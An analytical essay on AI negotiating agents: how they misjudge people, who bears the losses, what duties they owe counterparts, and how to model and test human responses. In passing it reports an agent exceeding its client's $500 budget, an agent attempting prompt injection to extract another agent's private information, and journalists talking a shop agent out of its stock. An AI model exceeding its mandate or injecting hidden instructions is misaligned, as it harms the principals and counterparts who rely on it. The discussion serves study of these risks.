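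Project Deal measures what a weaker agent costs the person it represents. Agents did all the negotiating, and the researchers didn't ask what the agents believed about people, so the prices and ratings don't show whether Opus or Haiku overestimates human rationality.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of retail negotiations between agents in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than in an even match, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit. One buyer's agent had a budget of $500 for a phone and agreed to pay $900. That loss belongs in the principal's row because the agent broke its instructions, and a less skilful seller might have got the same price.

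An agent can also be weak because it doesn't know its own client. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), agents swapped books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its client's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The market fell short of its potential mostly because agents lacked information about what their clients wanted, and much less because they traded badly. An auditor who only reran the trades with a stronger model would miss most of that shortfall. To measure it, the auditor needs each client's own ranking, collected separately.

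### Why the losses may not correct themselves

One objection to this accounting is that the principal loses too. A firm whose agent offers 10 gives up 39 dollars a deal and will presumably notice and fix the agent.

The objection is probably right for an error that large, but it is much weaker for an error of 10 dollars. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 such offers a year, offering 30 dollars instead of 40. The firm loses 4,500 dollars and its counterparts lose 15,500. A repair that costs 10,000 dollars would be worth making for the firm and its counterparts together, but not for the firm alone.

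The firm also has more reason to fix offers that are too high than offers that are too low. An agent that offers 50 instead of 40 costs the firm 7, while one that offers 30 costs it 4.5. People gain 12 from the high offer and lose 15.5 from the low one. If firms correct the errors that cost them most, the remaining errors will tend to be those that hurt the other side.

Some principals will keep an agent even when it loses them money. In a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe people who use agents as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort saved. A buyer who saves an hour on each purchase may keep an agent that loses 4.5 dollars on it. The objection fails completely when the principal has nothing at stake, as with the city that pays the same for its nurseries whoever gets the places, or when the low offer is not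 a mistake, as in the market full of machines.

Another reply is that many agents err in people's favour. For example, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). An honest audit has to count what people gain from such agents.

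But a principal's loss is not always someone else's gain. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment in which Claude ran a small shop, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Anthropic reports that the agent did not take up the offer. The shop missed out on about $85 in profit, and the customer didn't get the drinks.

Agents' generosity tends to benefit people who know how to ask for it, much as Boston's school assignment rule rewarded parents who had worked out the tactics. A supplier who loses a contract because one firm's agent is stingy gets nothing back when another firm's agent is generous to someone else. Averaging the two outcomes would give about zero, which would hide both the supplier's loss and the other person's gain.

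The most promising reply is that people and agents will learn from dealing with each other repeatedly. An agent whose low offers are refused can raise them. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment got no feedback until the end of the session, and the researchers leave open how beliefs would develop with earlier feedback.

Learning works if the agent meets the same people again and sees what it loses when they refuse its offers. It fails if the people it has misjudged stop coming. Suppose an agent deals with 40 machines and 60 people, and the best single offer to the whole group is 30. The 15 people who refuse it don't return, and the remaining 40 machines and 45 people all accept 30. From then on no one refuses, so the agent gets no further evidence that it should ever have offered 40.

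Better information also doesn't help people when machines outnumber them. If 60 percent of responders are machines, an agent that learns the market's overall acceptance rates perfectly will learn to offer 20. And when each side expects the other to defect, experience strengthens that expectation on both sides.

### What a negotiating agent owes the other side

If neither incentives nor experience will reliably protect people, perhaps the agent should have some duty towards them. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, by the Swedish journalist Colliander (2026), and *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarise the report.

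The company was considering having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how to make the agent cautious with other agents without making it overly suspicious.

Most of this concerns what an agent owes its own user, or how it should protect itself from other agents. A signed mandate binds the agent to the person who signed it, but not to the supplier it is negotiating with. Her interests are considered only through the lawyers' idea of a fair outcome, which could mean anything from telling her the truth to offering her 40.

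The more demanding version would require every agent to offer 40. In the market calculation, this would cost the principal 0.6 dollars a deal when 35 percent of responders are machines, 5.2 when 60 percent are and 16.2 when 80 percent are. At 35 percent, it is hard to see a good reason for the principal to refuse, since the responders gain more than 13 dollars a deal. At 80 percent, the principal could fairly object that most of the money goes to people whose machines would have taken less, and that those people could have sent better machines.

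Project Swap gives a rough measure of how much people lose when their agents are considerate of others. Its 201 participants were exchanging books, and the researchers told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also see that everyone got a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference. 凤凰网 reports that some of the considerate agents knowingly took books their users had ranked lower so that nobody would be left without one. Their consideration therefore left users slightly worse off, but a firm with thin margins might lose more than colleagues swapping summer reading did.

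Some evidence suggests that agents lose nothing by being fair to people. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better results in a negotiation competition. But their opponents were other agents, and warmth isn't the same as fairness, since a charming agent can still make somebody an unfair offer of 10 dollars.

A duty not to cheat would be easier to agree on. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over things like leases and job contracts. In one, an agent tried prompt injection, hiding an instruction in its message to make the other side's agent reveal private information. Banning this would mainly protect people with weaker agents, and it wouldn't help someone who gets an honest offer of 20.

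A business might also have a duty to deal fairly with a buyer who sends software. Kern (2026) raises this question in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. A car dealer, for example, could withhold its prices from an independent shopping agent. Kern put the question to the head of CarEdge, which has an interest in the answer because it sells automated negotiation to car buyers.

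The market calculation still gives the worry some support. Agents that hold out for half raise the offer to 50 for everybody. If a firm can refuse to deal with those agents, and their users then come in person, it can go back to offering 40 and earn 57 a deal instead of 50. The refusal hurts those users and also people who never had an agent, whose average falls from 50 to 38.

Responsibility for such losses is unsettled. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article about Project Deal on the news site legaltechnology.com, lists three parties that could be responsible: the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the model and the individual who wrote the agent's instructions. When one agent lies or overspends, an investigator can at least choose among these three.

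People have a harder case to make in a market full of AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that an economy of agents that nobody designed is emerging and may deepen inequality. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anyone with the authority to remedy it.

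Suppose a supplier who answers offers herself, rather than through an agent, is offered 20 and complains. The firm can show that its agent told no lies, correctly forecast her refusal and made the offer that served the firm best. The offer was low because 60 other suppliers had sent agents that never refuse an offer, and each had a good reason to do so. Only the marketplace operator could help her, by letting her prove that she is a person or by setting a minimum offer for everyone.

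## Choosing a better model of people and testing it

The agent that offered the supplier 20 correctly predicted that she would refuse, so a better model of people would not have helped her. When an agent's prediction is wrong, a developer can change its instructions or give it a different model of people. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Correction | Human data needed | Accuracy | How it fails |
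| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the agent that it faces people | None | Helps in some simple games, with little sign of it in longer ones | The effect depends on the wording |
| Asking it to predict before it acts | None, except to check the predictions | Helps if the agent can forecast well but doesn't bother | The agent acts sensibly on a wrong forecast |
| Fitting a quantal-response model | A few hundred choices in the same situation | Good in small games | No setting makes up for a mistake about people's aims |
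| Fine-tuning a language model on human choices | Up to millions of choices | Good on familiar tasks, often poor on new ones | Nothing warns the user that a task is unfamiliar |
| Planning anchored to human play | From half an hour of driving to millions of chess games | Good in Diplomacy | The people recorded may differ from the people the agent meets |

### Changing the instructions

In the guessing contest, GPT-5 guessed far higher against humans than against other AI models, so telling a model that it faces people can change how it plays. There is less evidence that this helps in longer games.

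A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further to be a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 models with their own versions from before post-training. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. The earlier versions, known as base models, predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When the prompt asked both versions to predict what a human would do, the base models still won 105 of 108. Asking for a naive, emotional or selfish player made no real difference either. (Both versions got the same prompts, so the prompts may have improved both without closing the gap.)

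Describing the particular person to a model doesn't seem to help it match their choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the choices of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. When the researchers told models details such as each participant's age, nationality and education, the models' fit to that person's choices changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

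A person's past choices are more informative than a biography. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) described people to a model by scoring traits, such as "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and chose the scores that best reproduced each person's choices in several games. The same scores then predicted most people's choices fairly well in a game not used to set them. So a firm should give its agent a supplier's past answers rather than a biography.

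As described earlier, GPT-4 took turns when it was asked to predict its partner's move before acting. The evidence from bargaining is weaker. In Yadav and colleagues' ultimatum games between models, proposers who first considered the other side's beliefs and aims came 0.16 closer to human norms, on the researchers' scale, than proposers who reasoned step by step in the ordinary way. But proposers who didn't reason at all came 0.14 closer. When the researchers allowed for similarities between repeated runs, most of the differences between reasoning methods were no longer reliable.

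Asking an agent to predict what the other side will do can also do harm. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made forecasts treat people as closer to perfectly rational, so an agent told to think about the other side may overestimate their rationality and act on that prediction. The instruction is easy to try, but the developer should first compare the forecasts with records of what people did.

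### Fitting a quantal-response model

Quantal response, which allows for inconsistent choices, extends to any number of options. A person picks option a with probability

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b))

where u is what an option is worth to them and the sum runs over all the options. If λ is 0, they choose at random. As λ grows, their choices approach a best response, as *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) notes.

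Someone with an α of 0.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's model values an offer of 30 out of 100 at 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 and a refusal at 0. If λ is 0.1, they accept with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73 percent. The table shows how this prediction changes with λ and which offer would earn the principal the most at each value.

| λ | Chance of accepting 30 | Best offer | Principal's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
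| 0.05 | 62% | 41 | 49.1 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 37 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 29 | 69.7 |

Suppose the true value is 0.1. An agent that assumes 0.5 expects people to be more consistent than they are and offers 29. It thinks 98 percent will accept, but only 69 percent do, so the principal loses 8.8 and the other person loses 13.9. An agent that assumes 0.05 offers 41. The principal then loses only 1.1, and the other person gains 5.5.

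The model needs little data because the log odds of acceptance, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal λu, which in this example rises in a straight line with the offer. In the earlier illustrative schedule, 50 percent of people accept an offer of 20 and 75 percent accept 30. A line through those two points predicts that 25 percent accept 10 and 90 percent accept 40, close to the schedule's 20 and 95 percent. A hundred answers at each of the two offers would be enough to estimate each rate to within about 10 percentage points.

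The same curve fits a hundred people who each have a firm but different limit and a hundred identical people who waver. The difference doesn't matter for a single offer, but it does if the agent repeats an offer of 20 to someone who has just refused it. A person with a firm limit will refuse again, while a person who wavers will accept half the time. The developer needs several answers from the same people to tell the two cases apart.

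The fit is good in simple games. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) measures it on twelve two-player games using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the actual ones. The standard model averaged 0.0093, about the same as predicting 50 percent for something that happens 57 percent of the time. A newer version averaged 0.0040, but it has more adjustable parameters, which usually improve the fit to the data used to fit the model.

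A still simpler model can be enough. The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) assumes that each opponent accepts any share above a personal threshold, and it estimates the spread of thresholds from thousands of past games. More patient opponents held out for more, but by much less than bargaining theory predicts. In replays of past games, a version that played only the equilibrium failed to reach a deal in 30 to 34 percent of games, compared with at most 0.15 percent for the final agent. About half the opponents were known to be AI agents, and the rest were undisclosed. Many replays also used the fitted thresholds to fill in how an opponent would have answered, which favours an agent designed around them.

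### Training language models on human choices

A developer who doesn't know which formula describes how people choose can train a model directly on their choices. The best-known example is Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 much smaller models on the same data. Before training, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned an average probability of about 48 percent to the choices people made. After training, it assigned 59 percent and a model more than twenty times larger assigned 60 percent, so size hardly mattered for predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments.

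All 14 trained models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones. A model trained on laboratory gambles may therefore be no better than an ordinary one at predicting what a supplier will do. Adding more participants doing the same tasks would help little, because each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain. A firm would probably do better to record more kinds of negotiation.

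Binz and colleagues report a more encouraging result for Centaur, which improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. The two findings may be compatible, because a trained model can improve on the model it started from and still perform worse than a different untrained model.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This could matter even to a firm that only wants to know how many suppliers will refuse, because without an account of why people choose as they do, it is hard to say when the predictions will stop working. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone judging such a model has to examine its training data carefully. A firm could start by checking whether the data contain anything like its own negotiations.

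The simplest alternative is to forecast with a base model, but whether that improves predictions depends on the length of the game. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people better in one-shot games, in choices between lotteries, and even in the first round of longer games. In bargaining, they were more accurate than base models in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 after that. So a post-trained model may better predict how a person will answer an opening offer, while a base model may better predict what happens after a refusal. Developers of closed models often don't release the base version, so a firm may not have the choice.

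Results from these one-shot games also don't suggest that models overestimate how rational people are. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, while the post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average and the base models' at 0.28. Noise in the predictions would lower both of the models' correlations.

### Planning close to human play

An agent that plans its moves only by imitating people will copy their mistakes, even if the imitation is accurate. Research on the board game Diplomacy produced a way to combine imitation with planning. In the game, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and write down their moves in secret. Only one can win outright, but players need to support one another's moves to get far. The research used a version in which players can't exchange messages.

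Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had a planner maximise

u − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here π is the planner's probabilities for each move, u is the average payoff they bring, and τ is the probabilities from a network trained to imitate people. The KL term is the divergence described above, so it grows as the planner's play departs from human play. A larger λ keeps the planner closer to human play and gives its own payoff less weight, which is the opposite of what λ does in quantal response.

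If the other players' moves are fixed, the best plan gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once in ten, but B is worth 1 point more. The planner chooses B 11 percent of the time when λ is 10, 23 percent when λ is 1, and almost always when λ is 0.1. If people chose all moves equally often, the rule would be the same as quantal response with a precision of 1/λ.

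Jacob and colleagues also found that adding some planning to imitation improved predictions of people. In chess, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for players rated around 1900, and from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for players rated around 1100. Pure imitation seems to have slightly underestimated how far ahead the stronger players looked.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built this idea into an agent called Diplodocus. The agent assumed that other players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so it used a range of λ values for them and a low value for its own moves. It therefore expected the others to play like people and chose a move near the best response.

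Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. An equal share of the score would be 14.3 percent.

| Agent | Trained on | Average score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
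| Diplodocus-High | Play anchored to people | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Play anchored less tightly to people | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Games against the imitation of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Games against itself | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. Their lead over DORA is too large to attribute to chance, but their lead over BRBot is not, so the tournament is stronger evidence for using human data than for anchoring in particular. In games among AI agents, where the margins of error were much smaller, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent.

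Overestimating rationality wasn't the only reason DORA failed. Training against copies of itself taught it one way of cooperating, while people used others, much as the bus driver and Google's car seem to have followed different equilibria. Starting from human play didn't prevent this. An agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained against itself scored only 15 percent among the AI agents.

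Later work found the same pattern in other games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents with little or no anchoring drifted far from human-like play during training, while strongly anchored agents stayed close to it.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the method to simulated driving. Cars trained only against copies of themselves caused a collision in 2.1 percent of trips among recorded human drivers. Anchoring them to 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7 percent. But the anchored cars left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of trips instead of 0.6, so the share of trips without any failure stayed at about 97 percent. That share rose to 97.6 percent with 30 hours of human driving. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the car,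 so the test doesn't show how live drivers would respond.

Half an hour of data was enough because a simulator supplied the equivalent of about 60 years of driving. A firm that negotiates with suppliers has no comparable simulator, because suppliers' behavior is hard to simulate.

### Acting when the model may be wrong

Even a well-fitted model leaves an agent unsure about the people it will meet next. On the illustrative schedule, the best offer is 40. Offering 50 instead costs the principal 7, while offering 20 costs the principal 17 and the responder 28. An offer that is somewhat too high is therefore cheaper than one that is far too low.

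However, that comparison is between an error of 10 and an error of 20, and the principal loses less by offering 30 than by offering 50. The case for generosity is stronger when the firm doesn't trust the schedule. Suppose the public might be more lenient or stricter than the schedule indicates. The table shows what the principal earns under three invented possibilities.

| Offer | Lenient public | Illustrative schedule | Strict public | Average |
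| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 36 |
| 30 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 28 | 49 |
| 40 | 60 | 57 | 45 | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If all three publics are equally likely, 40 is still the best offer, but 50 now beats 30. The agent should average over the possibilities instead of picking the most likely one. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a lenient public and a 30 percent chance of each of the others, planning only for the lenient public would lead it to offer 30. That offer would earn 50.8 on average, while 40 would earn 54.6.

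Proposing an even split isn't safe in every negotiation. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, a version of the agent that always proposed an even split failed to reach a deal in about 20 percent of the replays.

An agent that expects little rationality of people can also become too timid. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that training for politeness already leads language models to concede too much when they should be looking for buyers who would pay more. A developer who adds a warning that people are easily offended could make this worse. An agent that nobody ever refuses is probably giving too much away, since people refuse the best offer on the illustrative schedule 5 times in 100.

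An agent that underestimates how reliable people are can hurt the people its caution is meant to protect. If each of the ten workshops described earlier delivers on time 99 percent of the time, the large order is worth 86 to them in total and the small jobs are worth 60. An agent that assumes 95 percent will give them the small jobs, and they will lose 26. That is more than the 18 they would lose if the agent assumed 99 percent and the true rate were 95.

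The agent would also be patronising, because it would have decided on the owners' behalf that they weren't reliable enough. It could instead tell them the odds and let them choose, and replace the general rate with each workshop's own record as deliveries come in. Neither remedy is complete, because people often choose badly even when given a truthful explanation, and a new workshop has no record.

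### When a better model is used against people

Learning about individuals helps an agent avoid underestimating them, but it also makes them easier to exploit. An agent that could predict exactly which offers each person on the illustrative schedule would accept could give each of them the lowest offer that person would accept.

| | Principal | Counterpart | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone offered 40 | 57 | 38 | 95 |
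| Each person offered the lowest of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 that they accept | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Everyone offered 40, or 50 if they would refuse 40 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 100 |

In the second row, nobody refuses and no surplus is lost, but people are 12 worse off on average than if the agent had known only the schedule, and those willing to accept the worst offers get the least.

Withholding data about people wouldn't prevent this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that learned to negotiate from its own payoffs. The agent captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. An agent trained this way by negotiating with people would presumably find their weaknesses without being told about them.

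Yadav and colleagues propose guardrails that limit reasoning about other people's minds in high-risk settings, such as financial decisions and personal persuasion. But most negotiations are financial decisions, so a strict limit would also stop an agent from working out that a person will find an offer of 10 insulting.

A narrower rule would let the agent use what it knows about a person to improve an offer but never to lower it. The third row of the table shows that both sides then do better than when everyone gets 40, because the few people who would have refused 40 accept 50. But people would have a reason to pretend that they wouldn't take 40, and if everybody did so convincingly, the principal would earn only 50. A firm could also evade the rule by starting everyone at 10, so somebody would have to check that the starting offer is the one the firm would make to a stranger.

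*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a different objective for the agent. The agent tries to preserve people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, and it gives more weight to those with the least power. It allows for people not always choosing well, and it doesn't need to guess what any particular person wants, which makes it less likely to be patronising.

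The proposal is theoretical so far. It also relies on a model of how people pursue a given goal. If that model overestimates them, the agent will count options that people can't use. And a firm that wants a cheap supplier has little reason to adopt this objective unless someone requires it.

### An acceptance test

Before a firm uses a corrected agent, it should test the agent on real people who earn the amounts they agree to. The Diplomacy tournament is a good model in two ways: its participants ranged from beginners to experts, and they didn't know which player was the agent. But Bakhtin and colleagues paid people by the hour to discourage collusion, and in a bargaining test, people paid that way would lose no money by refusing an offer. Participants should also be told as much about the agent as real counterparts will be, since people may treat an offer differently when they know it comes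 from a machine.

The firm should randomly assign participants to the corrected agent, the current one, or a simple agent that always makes the same offer, chosen as the best one based on past acceptance rates. All three agents should face the same starting positions, as the different kinds of player did in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. The firm doesn't need the corrected agent if it does no better than the simple one.

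The test needs more participants if small errors matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5 to 25 percent, it needs about 50 people with each agent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent, it needs about 435 with each. Shares of the gain are also hard to measure with few people. From 40 sessions of their job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues could estimate only that the students' share was between 44.5 and 62.9 percent.

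Language models can reduce, but not eliminate, the need for human participants in these tests. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a method that combines human results with model predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 80 percent of a large simulated group would accept an offer, but its predictions for the real participants are 15 points too high on average. Subtracting that error gives a corrected estimate of 65 percent. The method saves money only if the model's errors are fairly regular. The paper also describes how to calculate the cheapest mix of human participants and model predictions.

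The firm should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. The conditions might look like this.

| Result | The agent passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals | The rate at each size of offer is within 5 points of its forecast |
| Principal's average | It is at least as high as with the fixed offer |
| Counterpart's average | It is at least as high as with the fixed offer |
| Each group of counterparts | No group does noticeably worse than with the fixed offer |

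An agent that gives everybody the least they will accept would pass the conditions on refusals and on the principal's earnings, but it would fail the condition on the counterpart's average. The groups might be small and large suppliers, or people with and without negotiating experience. Each group needs enough participants for its own comparison.

A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Binz and colleagues found that post-training moved Qwen models further from human behaviour with each generation they compared, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. After every update, the firm can easily rerun the agent's forecasts on the stored results to check whether they have got worse. It also needs some new sessions with live people, because an update can change the agent's offers without changing its forecasts.
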